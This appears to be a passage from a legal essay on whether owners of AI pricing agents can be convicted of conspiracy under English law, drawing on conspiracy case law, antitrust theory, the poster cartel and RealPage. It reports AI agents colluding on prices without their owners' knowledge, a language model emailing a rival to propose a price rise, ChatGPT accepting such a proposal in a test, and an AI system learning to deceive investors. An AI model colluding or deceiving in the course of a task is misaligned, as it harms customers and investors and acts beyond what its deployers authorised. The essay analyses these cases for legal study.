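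Mr Justice Paull explained why with an example quoted in a summary of *Regina v Griffiths and Others* (1965). A taxpayer reluctantly lets his accountant leave a false entry in his tax return. Hundreds of the accountant's other clients have done the same, perhaps "even all in the same way". The taxpayer has not conspired with those clients, because he has not knowingly joined a general agreement to defraud. If A and B had bought their agents from one supplier, they would be rather like two of the clients, except that each client at least agreed with the accountant to cheat.

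The comparison is weak because the accountant's clients took no notice of each other, whereas A's price depends every day on B's, and each owner may know what the other wants. *Regina v Dang (Manh Toan) and others* (2014), which concerned people who supply equipment to drug producers, helps the defence a little on this point. According to the Inner Temple Library's summary, a "generalised awareness" that someone might use the equipment to make drugs does not make the supplier a conspirator. He must share the producer's purpose and help for that reason. By analogy, A's owner does not become a conspirator merely by realising that B's owner is happy with the high price. But *Dang* was not about two people responding to each other either, and none of these judges had to decide whether doing so for weeks can amount to an agreement.

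The closest thing to an answer is a remark in *Thomson* (1965), where the defendant said he had only pretended to go along with a fraud. The Law Commission reports that the judge described an agreement as "signified by words or other means of communication between them". A price in a shop window is a communication to customers, and a rival who reads it has not received a message from the shop in any ordinary sense. The remark favours the defence, but it is not strong authority because the dispute in *Thomson* was about what the defendant intended.

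### What Parliament was trying to fix in 1977

English lawyers distrusted conspiracy charges long before AI pricing agents existed. In *Greenfield* (1973), quoted in *Conspiracy theories* (Gledhill and Noble, 2020), the Court of Appeal said that they had "long" regarded such charges "with suspicion". One reason was that, under the old judge-made offence, people could be guilty of conspiring to do something "unlawful" even if it was not a crime, and it was unclear what "unlawful" covered. One textbook included any unjustified combination to "insult, annoy, injure or impoverish another person". On that definition, two people who agreed to annoy a neighbour without justification would be guilty of a crime.

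The Law Commission's advisers objected that, even when everyone knew the facts, it could be impossible to tell whether a crime had taken place. Parliament largely accepted their solution. Section 5 of the *Criminal Law Act 1977* abolished the common-law offence, except for conspiracy to defraud and certain agreements to corrupt public morals or outrage public decency. The statutory offence that replaced it, in section 1, requires the conspirators to plan an actual crime.

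When Parliament acted against vagueness, the complaint was about the word "unlawful". Hardly anybody was complaining about "agree", which Parliament left undefined. Parliament's action therefore does not by itself show that courts should avoid making "agrees" vague now.

A better argument rests on the reason for keeping the offence, which is that it allows the police to intervene before anyone has done any harm. Conspiracy therefore punishes people at a very early stage. The Law Commission accepted this because it thought that having to prove an agreement was "a sufficient safeguard against the danger of punishing conduct too far removed" from a crime. If parallel behaviour is enough to count as an agreement, people can still be punished at that early stage, but without the safeguard.

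Other parts of the law fit this reading. Section 5(7) of the 1977 Act abolished the offence of attempting to conspire, so an owner who tried and failed to persuade a rival to agree would not be guilty under section 1, though he might have attempted the cartel offence. When the Law Commission reviewed conspiracy again in 2009, it thought the law was too generous to defendants in what it required them to know about the circumstances of the planned crime. It proposed relaxing that requirement, but wanted the need for an agreement stated more clearly.

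### Turner's argument

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and courts had to decide whether this requirement covered sellers who kept prices high merely by anticipating one another. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, took an economic approach and argued in a 1962 article, *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act*, that it should not cover them. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* (1996), an article about his work, describes his approach as still influential.

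Turner's argument begins with the premise that any sensible seller takes account of whatever affects its profit. One rival's reaction matters little in a market with hundreds of sellers, but it may matter more than anything else in a market with two. A's owner keeps the price at £20 because £500 every day is better than £900 once and nothing afterwards. To work that out, he has to predict what B will do, but he does not need B to promise anything. He reasons the same way as a market trader with a hundred competitors, but from different facts.

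Turner also asked what a court could order such a seller to do. Suppose a judge told both owners to ignore each other's likely reactions. A's owner would have to assume that B would stay at £20 whatever he did, so he would cut his price to £19 and expect to earn £900 a day. Under the same order, B's owner would cut to £18 and expect £800, and the price would keep falling towards £10. Customers would benefit, but the order would work only by making both owners act on an assumption they knew to be false. The judge could set a price instead, but would then be regulating the market.

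This second point applies only in part, because an English criminal court would be punishing the owners, not telling them what to charge. But people still need to know how to stay within the law. If keeping the price at £20 is a conspiracy, A's owner will want to know whether keeping it at £19 or £15 is one too, and section 1 gives him no way to find out.

Turner's argument is weaker for pricing agents in one respect, because an engineer can stop an agent from reading a rival's prices, whereas nobody can make a shopkeeper forget that his rival will react. This restriction might be less effective than it seems, because A's agent could still tell that B had undercut it when its own sales fell from 50 a day to none. It would also prevent A from promptly matching a genuine price cut. In any case, a rule about what software may read would be a new regulation, and a court could hardly read it into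 the word "agrees".

American courts have broadly followed Turner, but they have not made it very clear what counts as an agreement. William Page, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in *Communication and Concerted Action* that a plaintiff who alleges an agreement must produce a "plus factor", which is evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the sellers were merely responding to each other. An example is behaviour that would have been against a seller's interest unless the others had agreed to do the same. In *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act*, Page adds that the US Supreme Court treats tacit collusion as lawful but "tacit agreement" as prohibited by the statute, and that the term's meaning is a major source of uncertainty. Turner's critics, most famously Richard Posner, think he gave up on the word "agreement" too easily. Turner's argument has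 no authority in England, but it explains why the same prices can have an innocent cause.

### Where the charge against A and B fails

In *McDonnell* (1966), prosecutors charged a director with conspiring with a company for which he alone was responsible, and the judge threw out the charge. The Law Commission approved the ruling, because someone who has only "made a decision on his own" has not agreed with another person. A and B are two people, but each still only made a decision on his own when he switched on his agent.

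Over the next few weeks the agents try out prices and settle at £20. The report required that "the minds of the alleged conspirators should have come together", and at this stage the owners may not know what is happening. Whether the agents themselves could agree, and whether their agreement would bind the owners, is a separate question.

After two months, A's owner reads the records and leaves the agent running. If B's owner does the same, the prosecution's case is at its strongest, because both owners now understand the pattern and want it to continue. On the restrictive view they are still not conspirators, because they have a common purpose but no agreement. The case fails on the first question in the model directions, which is whether there was an agreement. If the only evidence is the prices and the records, the judge should probably stop the trial before the jury considers that question.

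An exchange of emails could change the result. If A's owner wrote, "Our pricing agents don't seem to be undercutting each other, so let's both leave them alone," and B's owner replied, "Fine by me," they would have an agreement to leave the agents alone, made on a known date, even though the price would stay at £20.

### The objection that this rewards delegation

To a customer, it is absurd that liability should depend on an agreement. If competition would have brought the price close to £10, the 100 people who buy the item each day together overpay by about £1,000. The owners could not lawfully have arranged this over the telephone, but each can leave the pricing to an agent and collect the same profit without agreeing anything. The rule also seems to encourage ignorance, since an owner who never contacts his rival and never looks at the records leaves very little evidence. As pricing agents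 become cheaper, more firms can get the profits of a cartel without the legal risk.

The defence has a good answer to part of this, which is that the owners did not delegate anything they could not lawfully have done themselves. A's owner could have checked the price in B's window every morning and matched it, and on the restrictive view he would have committed no crime. The unlawful act is agreeing, and his agent has not done that for him merely by watching prices faster and more persistently than he could. The answer is weaker if the agents do more than watch prices, for example by exchanging messages offering to hold a price. The owners could not lawfully do that in person, so it would be much harder to say that they had delegated only lawful work.

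Customers lose money whether or not there was an agreement. Defenders of the view respond that Parliament, not the courts, should extend the criminal law. The Law Commission's advisers knew that limiting conspiracy would let some people escape who seemed to deserve punishment. They called this an "inevitable and acceptable price to pay" for avoiding catch-all offences, and thought that Parliament should create such offences if they were needed. The courts have taken a similar approach. In *Mohan* (1975), a case about attempted crimes, the Court of Appeal said that judges "must not strain" to extend that offence and should leave any extension to Parliament. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v. Bhagwan*, a case about avoiding immigration controls, the House of Lords held that an agreement is not criminal merely because it might thwart what Parliament had hoped an Act would achieve.

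Price-fixing itself shows how Parliament, rather than the courts, is meant to create new crimes. By the time the House of Lords held in *Norris* that secret price-fixing was not a crime at common law, Parliament had already created the cartel offence for future cases and had chosen the word "agrees" to define it. A court that read the word more widely to catch pricing agents would be changing a fairly recent decision of Parliament.

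However, Parliament may not fill the gaps that courts leave to it. In *Saik* (2006), the owner of a bureau de change who had exchanged some $8 million admitted suspecting that the money came from crime. Suspicion was enough for the money-laundering offence itself, but the House of Lords quashed his conspiracy conviction because section 1(2) requires knowledge. Lord Nicholls conceded that the outcome was "not altogether satisfactory in terms of blameworthiness". The Law Commission recommended a change in 2009, but its *Conspiracy and Attempts* project page now records that the recommendations "have been accepted but will not be implemented".

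The reply also depends on there being a gap in the statute. In *Saik* the statute used the word "know", and the defendant had only suspected. But the 1977 Act does not define agreement, so a prosecutor can argue that no extension is necessary because what A and B did was already an agreement in the ordinary sense, and that a jury could infer it from their conduct.

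## The view that an agreement can be inferred from conduct

On the broader view, the owners of A and B did make an agreement, but with prices instead of words.

The Law Commission thought it "a matter of common sense" that an agreement may be tacit or inferred from collaborative action, but a tacit agreement is different from an inferred one. An inferred agreement may have been explicit but made without witnesses, so jurors have to infer it from what happened afterwards. A tacit agreement is made without words, through the parties' conduct. The case against A and B depends on a tacit agreement, and the Law Commission did not explain which kinds of action would be enough to make one. Calling the action "collaborative" also assumes part of what the prosecutor has to prove, because two shops that watch each other are not necessarily working together.

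### How jurors find an agreement that nobody recorded

English judges have let juries infer conspiracies for more than two centuries. In *Brisac* (1803), Mr Justice Grose called conspiracy "a matter of inference" from criminal acts that the accused did for an apparent common purpose. In *Murphy* (1837), Mr Justice Coleridge told jurors that the prosecution need not prove that the defendants had met to concoct a scheme. The jury could conclude that the defendants had conspired if they had pursued the same object, often by the same means, with each doing a different part.

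The case against Rush and Leighton was largely circumstantial too. According to the Court of Appeal, the prosecutors relied on meetings, messages and payments between people and companies with no apparent commercial relationship. A spreadsheet seized from Winnington allocated Rush money from a line of 25 copper deals, although his company appeared on the invoices for only three. Honest dealers are not usually paid for other people's deals, and an agreement explained the payments. A prosecutor of A and B would want similar evidence, such as a payment from one shop to the other, or A pretending to be out of stock so that B could sell its half.

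Pieces of circumstantial evidence can together prove an agreement even if none would be enough alone. In *Exall* (1866), Chief Baron Pollock compared such evidence to a rope, whose cords can together hold a weight that would break any one of them. But jurors have to be sure of guilt, and in *Jabber* (2006) Lord Justice Moses said that inferring it from a combination of circumstances means rejecting "all realistic possibilities consistent with innocence". With A and B, the obvious innocent possibility is Turner's, that each owner worked out for himself that undercutting is unprofitable.

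An owner's silence might strengthen the case a little. Rush and Leighton declined to answer questions in interview and did not give evidence. Under the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, jurors may in some circumstances hold silence against a defendant, though they cannot convict on silence alone.

### A shared purpose, whatever the method

The Court of Appeal held in *Rush and Leighton* that a conspirator need not know the method, relying on *Ali* and *Papachristos*.

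*Ali* (2011) concerned a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Prosecutors charged the defendants with conspiracy to murder and, separately, with conspiracy to murder by detonating bombs on aircraft. The first jury convicted some of them on the broad charge but could not agree on the narrow one. A second jury then convicted them on the narrow charge. They appealed on the ground that the first verdict already covered the second charge, and lost. Lord Justice Thomas said that prosecutors generally describe a conspiracy in broad terms. A courier who makes one trip and the person who runs the whole operation can both be guilty of the same conspiracy to import drugs. The judge accounts for the difference when sentencing, and might give the courier five years and the organiser 25.

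In *Papachristos* (2014), a corruption case, the defence argued that someone who had contemplated bribery over only one product, a fuel additive called TEL, could not be guilty of a conspiracy that covered others. The court disagreed. Lord Justice Fulford said that conspirators need "a shared common purpose or design in conformity with the charge", but need not all know the "full range of ways in which the agreement was to be executed".

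Suppose A's owner had agreed with B's owner that both shops would sell at £20. The shops' use of different software would not matter, because the prosecution could allege an agreement to fix the price without mentioning the software.

However, in both cases there was plenty of evidence that the defendants had planned something with somebody, and the dispute was about how much the plan covered. A broad charge makes it easier to place a person inside an agreement, but it doesn't prove that one exists. A charge can also be too broad, as it would be if the common purpose were "to make as much profit as possible", which every shop in the country shares.

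### Offer and acceptance by price

The best argument that prices alone can amount to an agreement comes from Richard Posner, then an American law professor and later a federal judge, who replied to Turner in a 1969 article, *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws*. Turner thought that sellers in a small market could not help taking account of each other. Posner answered that having few sellers does not automatically lead to a high price. Each seller has to choose to hold back, which only makes sense if he expects the others to do the same. In Posner's view, a seller who holds back is making an offer, and his rivals accept it by holding back too.

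Suppose A's owner raises his price from £12 to £20, giving up £100 a day until B follows. The increase is of no use to customers, and it can only make him money if B's owner understands it. B's owner could charge £19 and make £900 a day. Instead he charges £20 and makes £500, because he expects A to stay at that price. Each owner has given up money he could have made that day, relying on the other to do the same. Posner would call that a meeting of minds. The prosecutor could even answer Viscount Dilhorne's question of what the parties agreed to do by saying that each agreed to charge £20 for as long as the other did.

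English courts sometimes infer a contract in a similar way. In *Brogden v Metropolitan Railway* (1877), a coal merchant and a railway company had never formally completed their draft contract, but had ordered, delivered and paid for coal on its terms. The House of Lords held that they were bound by it. But the draft in *Brogden* set out the terms, and there is no such document for A and B. More importantly, a court in a contract case considers how a person's conduct would look to a reasonable observer, whereas a jury in a conspiracy trial must decide what the defendants really had in mind. B's owner may look like a man accepting an offer when he has only noticed that following A is profitable.

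Posner also answered Turner's point that no court could sensibly order sellers to ignore each other. A court can punish them instead, which changes what is profitable. A earns about £500 a day more at £20 than it would under competition. If it had a one in four chance of being caught, a penalty of more than £2,000 for each day at the high price would make undercutting the better choice. The penalty would give A's owner a reason to cut his price, but he would still not know how far he had to cut it to avoid being punished.

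American courts did not adopt Posner's suggestion, and Posner himself did not apply it when he decided the *Text Messaging* litigation as an appeals judge in Chicago in 2015. His opinion rejected a claim against mobile phone companies and treated tacit collusion as lawful.

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, criticised how the law defines an agreement in *On the Meaning of Horizontal Agreements in Competition Law* (2011) and in a book, *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013). Courts use phrases such as "meeting of minds", which describe sellers who coordinate silently just as well as sellers who talk. In practice they look for communication, but they have never said clearly what counts. A nod counts and a price increase usually does not, even though a seller can use either to send a rival the same message.

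Kaplow also pointed out what he called a paradox of proof, which is that matching high prices are weaker evidence of an agreement in markets where silent coordination is easy, and customers are most at risk in those markets. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 pairs of shops have secretly agreed on a price, and that 95 of those end up charging the same high price. If silent coordination is hard, perhaps 10% of the other 900 pairs reach a matching high price anyway, which is 90 pairs. A pair with matching high prices is then about 51% likely to have agreed. If silent coordination is easy, 80% might manage it, or 720 pairs, and the likelihood falls to about 12%. Good pricing agents would make silent coordination easy in more markets.

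Kaplow concluded that the law should ask directly whether sellers are coordinating on high prices. That is a serious argument about what competition law should prohibit, but it does not work well in a criminal trial under section 1, where the agreement is the offence. If silent coordination becomes more common, the innocent explanation for matching prices becomes more likely, and the defendant is entitled to the benefit of that doubt. A probability of 51% or 12% falls far short of the criminal standard, which requires the jury to be sure.

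### When people agree and software carries it out

Some deployers could be convicted even if Posner's argument is rejected. The clearest British example is the poster cartel, which the CMA's *Case 50223* (2016) describes in detail.

GB eye, a Sheffield company, produced posters and supplied them to Trod, an online retailer in Birmingham. In 2010 GB eye also began selling on Amazon, where it undercut Trod, and Trod complained. In March 2011 a GB eye employee first "eased off" the company's prices, and its Monday orders fell from 416 to 231. He and a senior person at Trod then agreed that neither company would undercut the other on Amazon. On 25 March he told his colleagues that Trod had "agreed not to undercut us on Amazon and I have agreed to reciprocate".

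Trod and GB eye first changed prices by hand, but GB eye's products had around 16,000 Amazon listings, so it bought repricing software, which went live on 14 April. The program normally undercut competitors by 25p, but a special rule made it match Trod's price unless a third seller was cheaper. Trod used a different program with an "ignore list" of sellers that it would not undercut, and put GB eye on the list. GB eye was soon charging the same as Trod on 99% of its listings.

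The two men monitored the software and, when prices slipped, emailed each other to find out whose program was at fault. In April 2011 the man at Trod threatened to take GB eye off the list and "sell all of your posters at a loss". In September 2012 he took it off, and told GB eye to let him know when its software was repaired. The same threat of retaliation keeps A and B at £20, but here the man at Trod put it in writing.

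The arrangement lasted until at least July 2015. The CMA fined Trod £163,371 and gave GB eye immunity because it had reported the cartel. The CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* (2016) records that Trod's managing director, Daniel Aston, undertook not to act as a director of any UK company for five years. The CMA reached its decision under the Competition Act, so no jury considered the evidence, and it found "an agreement and/or concerted practice" without having to choose between them. But a jury would have had little trouble finding an agreement, because the emails show two people exchanging promises on a known date. Because the exchange took place in 2011, a prosecutor using the cartel offence would also have had to prove dishonesty.

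If the emails between GB eye and Trod had disappeared, their software settings alone would still be fairly good evidence that they had agreed. Each company had entered the other's Amazon seller number and given it special treatment. A seller that undercuts everyone except one rival needs a reason for the exception. GB eye had a possible innocent reason, since Trod was an important customer that it did not want to lose, but Trod had no such reason to spare GB eye. A and B have no settings like these, and there is no third shop that they treat differently from the way they treat each other.

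In the United States, the Department of Justice (2015) brought a criminal charge against David Topkins, alleging a "continuing agreement, understanding, and concert of action" to fix the prices of certain posters on Amazon between September 2013 and January 2014. PYMNTS's *Justice Department Pursues First Case Of Online Price Fixing* reports that prosecutors alleged he and others had chosen particular algorithms to coordinate their price changes, and had written code to set prices "in conformity with this agreement". Topkins faced up to ten years in prison. The Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing* records that he agreed to plead guilty, cooperate and pay a fine of $20,000. The National Law Review notes that the sellers had also discussed prices directly, so the algorithm did not have to prove the agreement by itself.

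### When rivals share a tool and expect each other to follow it

If the shops had never dealt with each other but used the same pricing supplier, the prosecutor would have to connect them through that supplier. The most helpful English case is *Meyrick* (1929). Two Soho nightclub owners, Kate Meyrick and Luigi Ribuffi, had made separate bargains to bribe the same police sergeant, but the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld their convictions for a single conspiracy. The same court later explained in *Griffiths* that the clubs were in a small area, so the owners might well have known what was going on between the clubs and the police. The lime-buying farmers in *Griffiths* had no such knowledge of one another.

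*Meyrick* sets a low bar for prosecutors, because knowing that a neighbour pays bribes is different from agreeing with him that both will. Later cases such as *Mehta* and *Shillam* require a shared design, so it is unsafe to rely on knowledge alone. A prosecutor would want evidence that A's owner signed up *because* B's owner had, and vice versa. Evidence that the supplier promised each owner that the other would follow its recommendations would be better still. An owner who accepted on those terms would be joining a plan that he knew included his rival. If the plan was to follow the supplier's prices, it could also be indirect price-fixing under the cartel offence.

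The American litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, shows what such evidence might look like. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee allowed tenants' claims to proceed. He was most persuaded by the allegation that each landlord had provided private data knowing that RealPage would collect the same from its competitors and use all of it to recommend rents. The US Department of Justice brought its own civil case in August 2024. It quoted a landlord who said he liked the product because it used other subscribers' data, and added, "That's classic price fixing". The remark is very clear evidence of what one user understood, but a prosecutor would still need to show that a second user had the same understanding and that the two were relying on each other.

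In November 2025 the Department of Justice and RealPage proposed a settlement that would restrict the software's use of competitors' private data, with no admission of wrongdoing. By then, landlords had agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle the tenants' claims. Those settlements did not establish whether the landlords had agreed with each other. The 2023 ruling found only that the allegations were plausible, which is a much lower standard than the criminal requirement that a jury be sure.

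By contrast, a federal judge in Nevada dismissed a case about Las Vegas hotels in 2024, partly because the hotels had started using the pricing software at different times over about ten years, and partly because the complaint did not show that the software pooled their confidential data. Timing is useful evidence because competitors who all sign up in the same month may well have talked, while those who sign up over a decade probably just bought a popular product.

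The British investigation is at an earlier stage. According to the CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), it began on 24 February 2026 and concerns Hilton, IHG, Marriott and CoStar. CoStar owns STR, which collects data from hotels and provides them with data including occupancy, average daily room rates, revenue per available room and future demand, according to a law firm's note, Knights' *CMA investigation into hotel data sharing*. The CMA is concerned that sharing sensitive data, even through a third party, makes it easier for competitors to predict each other's behaviour and coordinate. It has reached no view on whether anyone broke the law, and Knights expects the current phase to continue until January 2027.

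CoStar has said it is surprised, because companies and governments have used the service for decades. American customers sued STR, CoStar and six hotel groups in February 2024 over similar exchanges of information (BTN Europe, *UK's CMA launches investigation into Hilton, IHG and Marriott*). CoStar and hotels including Hilton, Marriott and Hyatt defeated a consumer lawsuit in September 2025, according to a news report on bbc.bm (2026).

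The hotels investigation concerns the Chapter I prohibition, and the public facts would make a weak conspiracy case. RealPage recommended a rent, whereas STR supplies figures about the market and each hotel chooses its own price. Two hotels could study the same figures without agreeing on anything. The case would be stronger if revenue managers at two of the chains had told each other that they would hold their rates whenever the data showed the other doing so. The prosecutor would also have to identify those managers. In a large company, one person may have bought the tool, another supplied the data and a third set the prices, and perhaps none of them knew enough to agree to anything with a competitor.

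### When rivals announce their pricing rules

Shops that exchange no private messages and have no common supplier can still communicate publicly. Suppose A's owner puts a notice on his website saying, "Our software will follow any price increase by B within the hour, and match any cut." The next day, B's website carries the same notice about A, and both prices go to £20.

This is much closer to Posner's offer and acceptance than two price changes alone are. It also fits what the judge in *Thomson* said about agreement by words "or other means of communication", because the owners have used words, even though everyone else can read them too. A jury could reasonably ask who the notice was for. Many shops promise to match price cuts, which is useful to customers, but a promise to follow price *increases* is no use to any customer, so B's owner is the most likely intended reader.

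The defence would say that each owner was only describing how his software worked, perhaps because he believed in openness. That defence would probably succeed if A's notice stood alone. In 2010 the American Federal Trade Commission accused U-Haul, a truck rental company, of inviting its competitor Budget to collude, partly because U-Haul's chairman had told investors that the company was holding its prices up and giving Budget time to follow. The Commission did not allege that Budget had accepted, and the case settled. In England, an unanswered invitation could not be a conspiracy.

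Whether an agreement can be inferred depends on B's identical notice and its details. If B copied A's unusual wording, named A and raised its price only after posting the notice, a jury could be sure that B's owner had read the offer and was answering it. If B's notice was a standard paragraph that the software company supplied to every customer, the jury would have much weaker evidence of this. Publishing the notices might also help the owners rely on the defences in section 188B.

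### When each owner buys a different agent

A prosecutor's case is weakest in the original example, where A and B separately buy different learning agents and tell them to maximise profit. The law firm Osborne Clarke's guide, *Competition, antitrust and trade*, accepts that such systems may learn to coordinate "even without human intent to collude".

Posner's argument is much weaker when learning agents set the prices. When A's owner raised his price by hand and gave up £100 a day, the sacrifice suggested that he was inviting B to follow. But a learning agent tries out unprofitable prices all the time. Its first day at £20 may have been one experiment among hundreds, and A's owner may not have known about it. B's agent then responded through the same kind of trial and error. Neither owner decided to offer or accept anything, although an observer might see an offer and an acceptance.

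The prosecutor has a stronger case once both owners have read their records and left the agents running. But *Siracusa*, which concerns inferring consent from a failure to stop, does little to help prove that a conspiracy existed at all. Nor has either owner done anything that the other could recognise as acceptance. A's owner could see B's owner move to £20 by hand, but when B's owner reads a report and does nothing, the price stays the same, and A's owner cannot tell whether B's owner has approved the pattern or never looked.

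Evidence from outside the market could fill that gap. The owners might have discussed their agents at a trade fair. A consultant working for both might have told each that the other was happy to leave things alone. Or both might have switched off their agents' experiments in the same week, just after the price had held at £20 for a month, and been unable to explain why. Any of these would give a jury evidence that the owners acted in relation to each other. Without it, the jury has only two private decisions and a price that would be the same if neither owner had ever thought about the other.

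If the agents had instead been able to exchange messages, and A's agent had proposed £20 and B's had replied "agreed", there would be an offer and an acceptance in plain English, though neither would have come from an owner.

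## The view that deployers are bound by what their agents agree

When a shop's pricing agent writes to a rival and makes a deal, it seems fair to hold the shop to that deal. The owner chose the agent, gave it an email account and kept the extra profit. If the owner had sent a salesman with the same message, someone at the shop would have a criminal case to answer.

Asil and Wollmann, in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, make a detailed case for this view under American law. In their example, firm A hands its pricing to a large language model that can send email. The model, perhaps without A's manager knowing, writes to firm B's pricing manager, "Raise your prices 20% tomorrow, and I will raise mine," and B's manager accepts. The proposal resembles one that the president of American Airlines allegedly made by telephone to the chairman of Braniff Airways, who turned it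 down. Asil and Wollmann conclude that both firms and B's manager could be guilty of a crime. They do not extend the argument to agents that only watch each other's prices, because tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful in the United States.

### Finding agreement and intent in a machine

The Sherman Act requires at least two separate parties and an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove intent. Asil and Wollmann think most of this is easy to prove in their example, since A and B are separate firms and American courts condemn price-fixing between competitors without asking whether it was reasonable. The difficulty is showing that a machine can agree and intend.

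Proponents of this view take their definition of agreement from *American Tobacco* (1946), in which the US Supreme Court referred to "a unity of purpose". The model's purpose is to maximise A's profit, and B's manager wants to maximise B's. Both firms can earn more by raising prices together than by competing, so their purposes converge once the emails start. The emails also count as the arrangement, because American courts ask whether a party's words look like assent, whatever the party privately thinks.

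In July 2023 Asil and Wollmann tried a similar proposal on ChatGPT. They told it to act as "PricingGPT", a system for maximising a company's profits, and to assume that both firms would benefit from a 20% price increase. It replied, "I accept the proposal to increase prices by 20%." In another session it replied that it had no authority to accept offers. The test is poor evidence of how often a pricing agent would accept such a proposal, because the prompt supplied the economic reasoning and asked for a yes or a no. But the legal argument requires only that one agent write one acceptance, which current models can do.

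Asil and Wollmann give four reasons for treating such an acceptance as real. First, American courts care more about the substance of price-fixing than its form. Second, firms would have a loophole if the acceptance did not count. Third, a machine that converses like a person offers the same evidence of thought as other people do, an argument they adapt from Alan Turing. Fourth, 49 American states have adopted a model law on electronic contracts, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human looked at the terms.

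On intent, the US Supreme Court held in *Gypsum* (1978) that knowing the probable consequences of one's actions is enough. When Asil and Wollmann asked ChatGPT about collusion, it answered that prices would rise and consumers would suffer, and that most countries treat collusion as illegal. They point out that American courts convict psychopaths, who know the rules without caring about them. They also rely on a 1987 case in which a court combined the knowledge of a clerk who handled large cash transactions with that of another employee who understood the reporting rules, and convicted their bank of failing to report the transactions. Asil and Wollmann argue that if a company can be guilty when no single employee was, it can also be guilty because of what its machine knew.

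A machine cannot go to prison or pay a fine, so the last step is to attribute its guilt to the firm. Under the American rule of respondeat superior, a company is criminally liable for crimes that its employees and agents commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. A's model had the job of setting prices and did it for A's benefit.

Asil and Wollmann suggest that American courts *could* accept this view. They acknowledge that courts have treated earlier software as a tool, which has no guilt that could be attributed to its user.

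### Whether software can be the other person

In England, the obstacle to this argument is the phrase "any other person or persons" in section 1 of the Criminal Law Act 1977. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, "person" in a statute normally includes a company or another body of people as well as a human being, but it does not include a computer program. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) states that AI systems have no separate legal personality, so they cannot hold rights or owe duties in their own name. Legal personality does not depend on intelligence, and the paper notes that some temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it.

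The argument from Turing therefore fails. Even if A's agent thinks exactly as a human being does, that does not make it a person in the sense that section 1 requires. The comparison with psychopaths fails for the same reason, because a psychopath is already a person and the question is whether to excuse him.

The exclusions in section 2 of the 1977 Act for spouses, young children and intended victims show that a real meeting of minds is not always enough for a conspiracy. A nine-year-old can understand and agree to his father's plan to steal sweets, and a husband and wife can both intend to commit a burglary, but neither plan is a conspiracy. It would be odd if a person could conspire with a pricing agent but not with a child who understands the plan. The exclusions apply only if the excluded person is the only other party throughout the agreement, so a couple who recruit a friend lose their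 protection.

*McDonnell* held that a director could not conspire with a company for which he alone was responsible. The director and the company were two legal persons, but only one mind was at work, so he had nobody to agree with. The position of A's owner and his agent is the reverse, because somebody who accepts Asil and Wollmann's account of machines might find two minds, but there is only one person. A conspiracy needs two persons and two minds, so if an owner who runs Shop A Ltd by himself discussed a cartel with a language model, neither the company nor the software would be a second conspirator.

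The remaining comparison, with contracts, has more force because English businesses also make contracts by computer. If A's website sells a kettle while the owner is asleep, A still has to deliver it. According to the comments on the American model law, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". This is a sensible rule for sales, because the customer needs to be able to rely on them. But a court that enforces the sale decides only that the shop must keep its bargain, not that the owner had this customer or this kettle in mind. For conspiracy, the Law Commission's 1976 report required the minds of the conspirators to have come together, and a sleeping owner who has never heard of the proposal does not meet that requirement.

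### The gap this leaves

The Law Commission's 2025 paper gives the example of two AI agents, deployed by competing firms, that collude on price without the firms' knowledge. It calls a case in which nobody is responsible for what an AI system has done a "liability gap".

In its most detailed criminal example, a company lets an AI system write to potential investors, and the system learns that false statements persuade more of them to sign. No employee reads the messages. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it can be a crime to make such a statement knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know about the false statements, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company was reckless, meaning that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks that might be hard to prove if the system's behaviour was difficult to foresee.

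A prosecutor of A's owner would have a harder case. The investor offence can be committed recklessly, but nobody can recklessly agree with a rival he has never dealt with. An owner who gives a language model an email account and a profit target may be running an obvious risk that it will propose a cartel, but running that risk is not an offence under section 1.

One way to close the gap would be to give some AI systems legal personality, which the Law Commission discusses but does not recommend. The systems could then be held responsible, and might have an incentive to behave. But developers could use them as "liability shields", and a system would need money of its own for a fine to have any effect. If A's agent became a person who could commit crimes, it could also be the "other person" that section 1 requires for a conspiracy, and A's owner could conspire with his own software without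 any contact with B. Parliament could avoid that result, since legal persons need not all have the same rights and duties, but it would have to consider section 1 when drafting the change. The Law Commission doubts that any existing system is advanced enough to justify legal personality.

### How a company becomes guilty

The agent need not be a legal person for the American argument to work if its conduct can count as the company's. Shop A Ltd is a legal person. If the law treated the agent's emails and apparent intention as A Ltd's own, A Ltd and B's manager would be two parties to one agreement.

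English criminal law attributes states of mind to companies much more cautiously. At common law the prosecution must show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will". In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the shop's manager had not checked. The House of Lords held that Tesco could avoid conviction by blaming him, because the manager of one shop among hundreds was not its directing mind. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the test in practice covered only board members. It was easiest to satisfy against small companies, where the director often did everything himself.

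Parliament first avoided the problem by creating offences of failing to prevent certain crimes, such as bribery and fraud, but it has not done this for price-fixing. In 2023 it made companies liable for economic crimes committed by their senior managers. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, replaced that rule with one that covers offences generally. To convict Shop A Ltd under section 250, a prosecutor would have to prove that:

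1. an individual played a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to manage them;
2. that individual committed an offence; and
3. he was acting within the actual or apparent scope of his authority.

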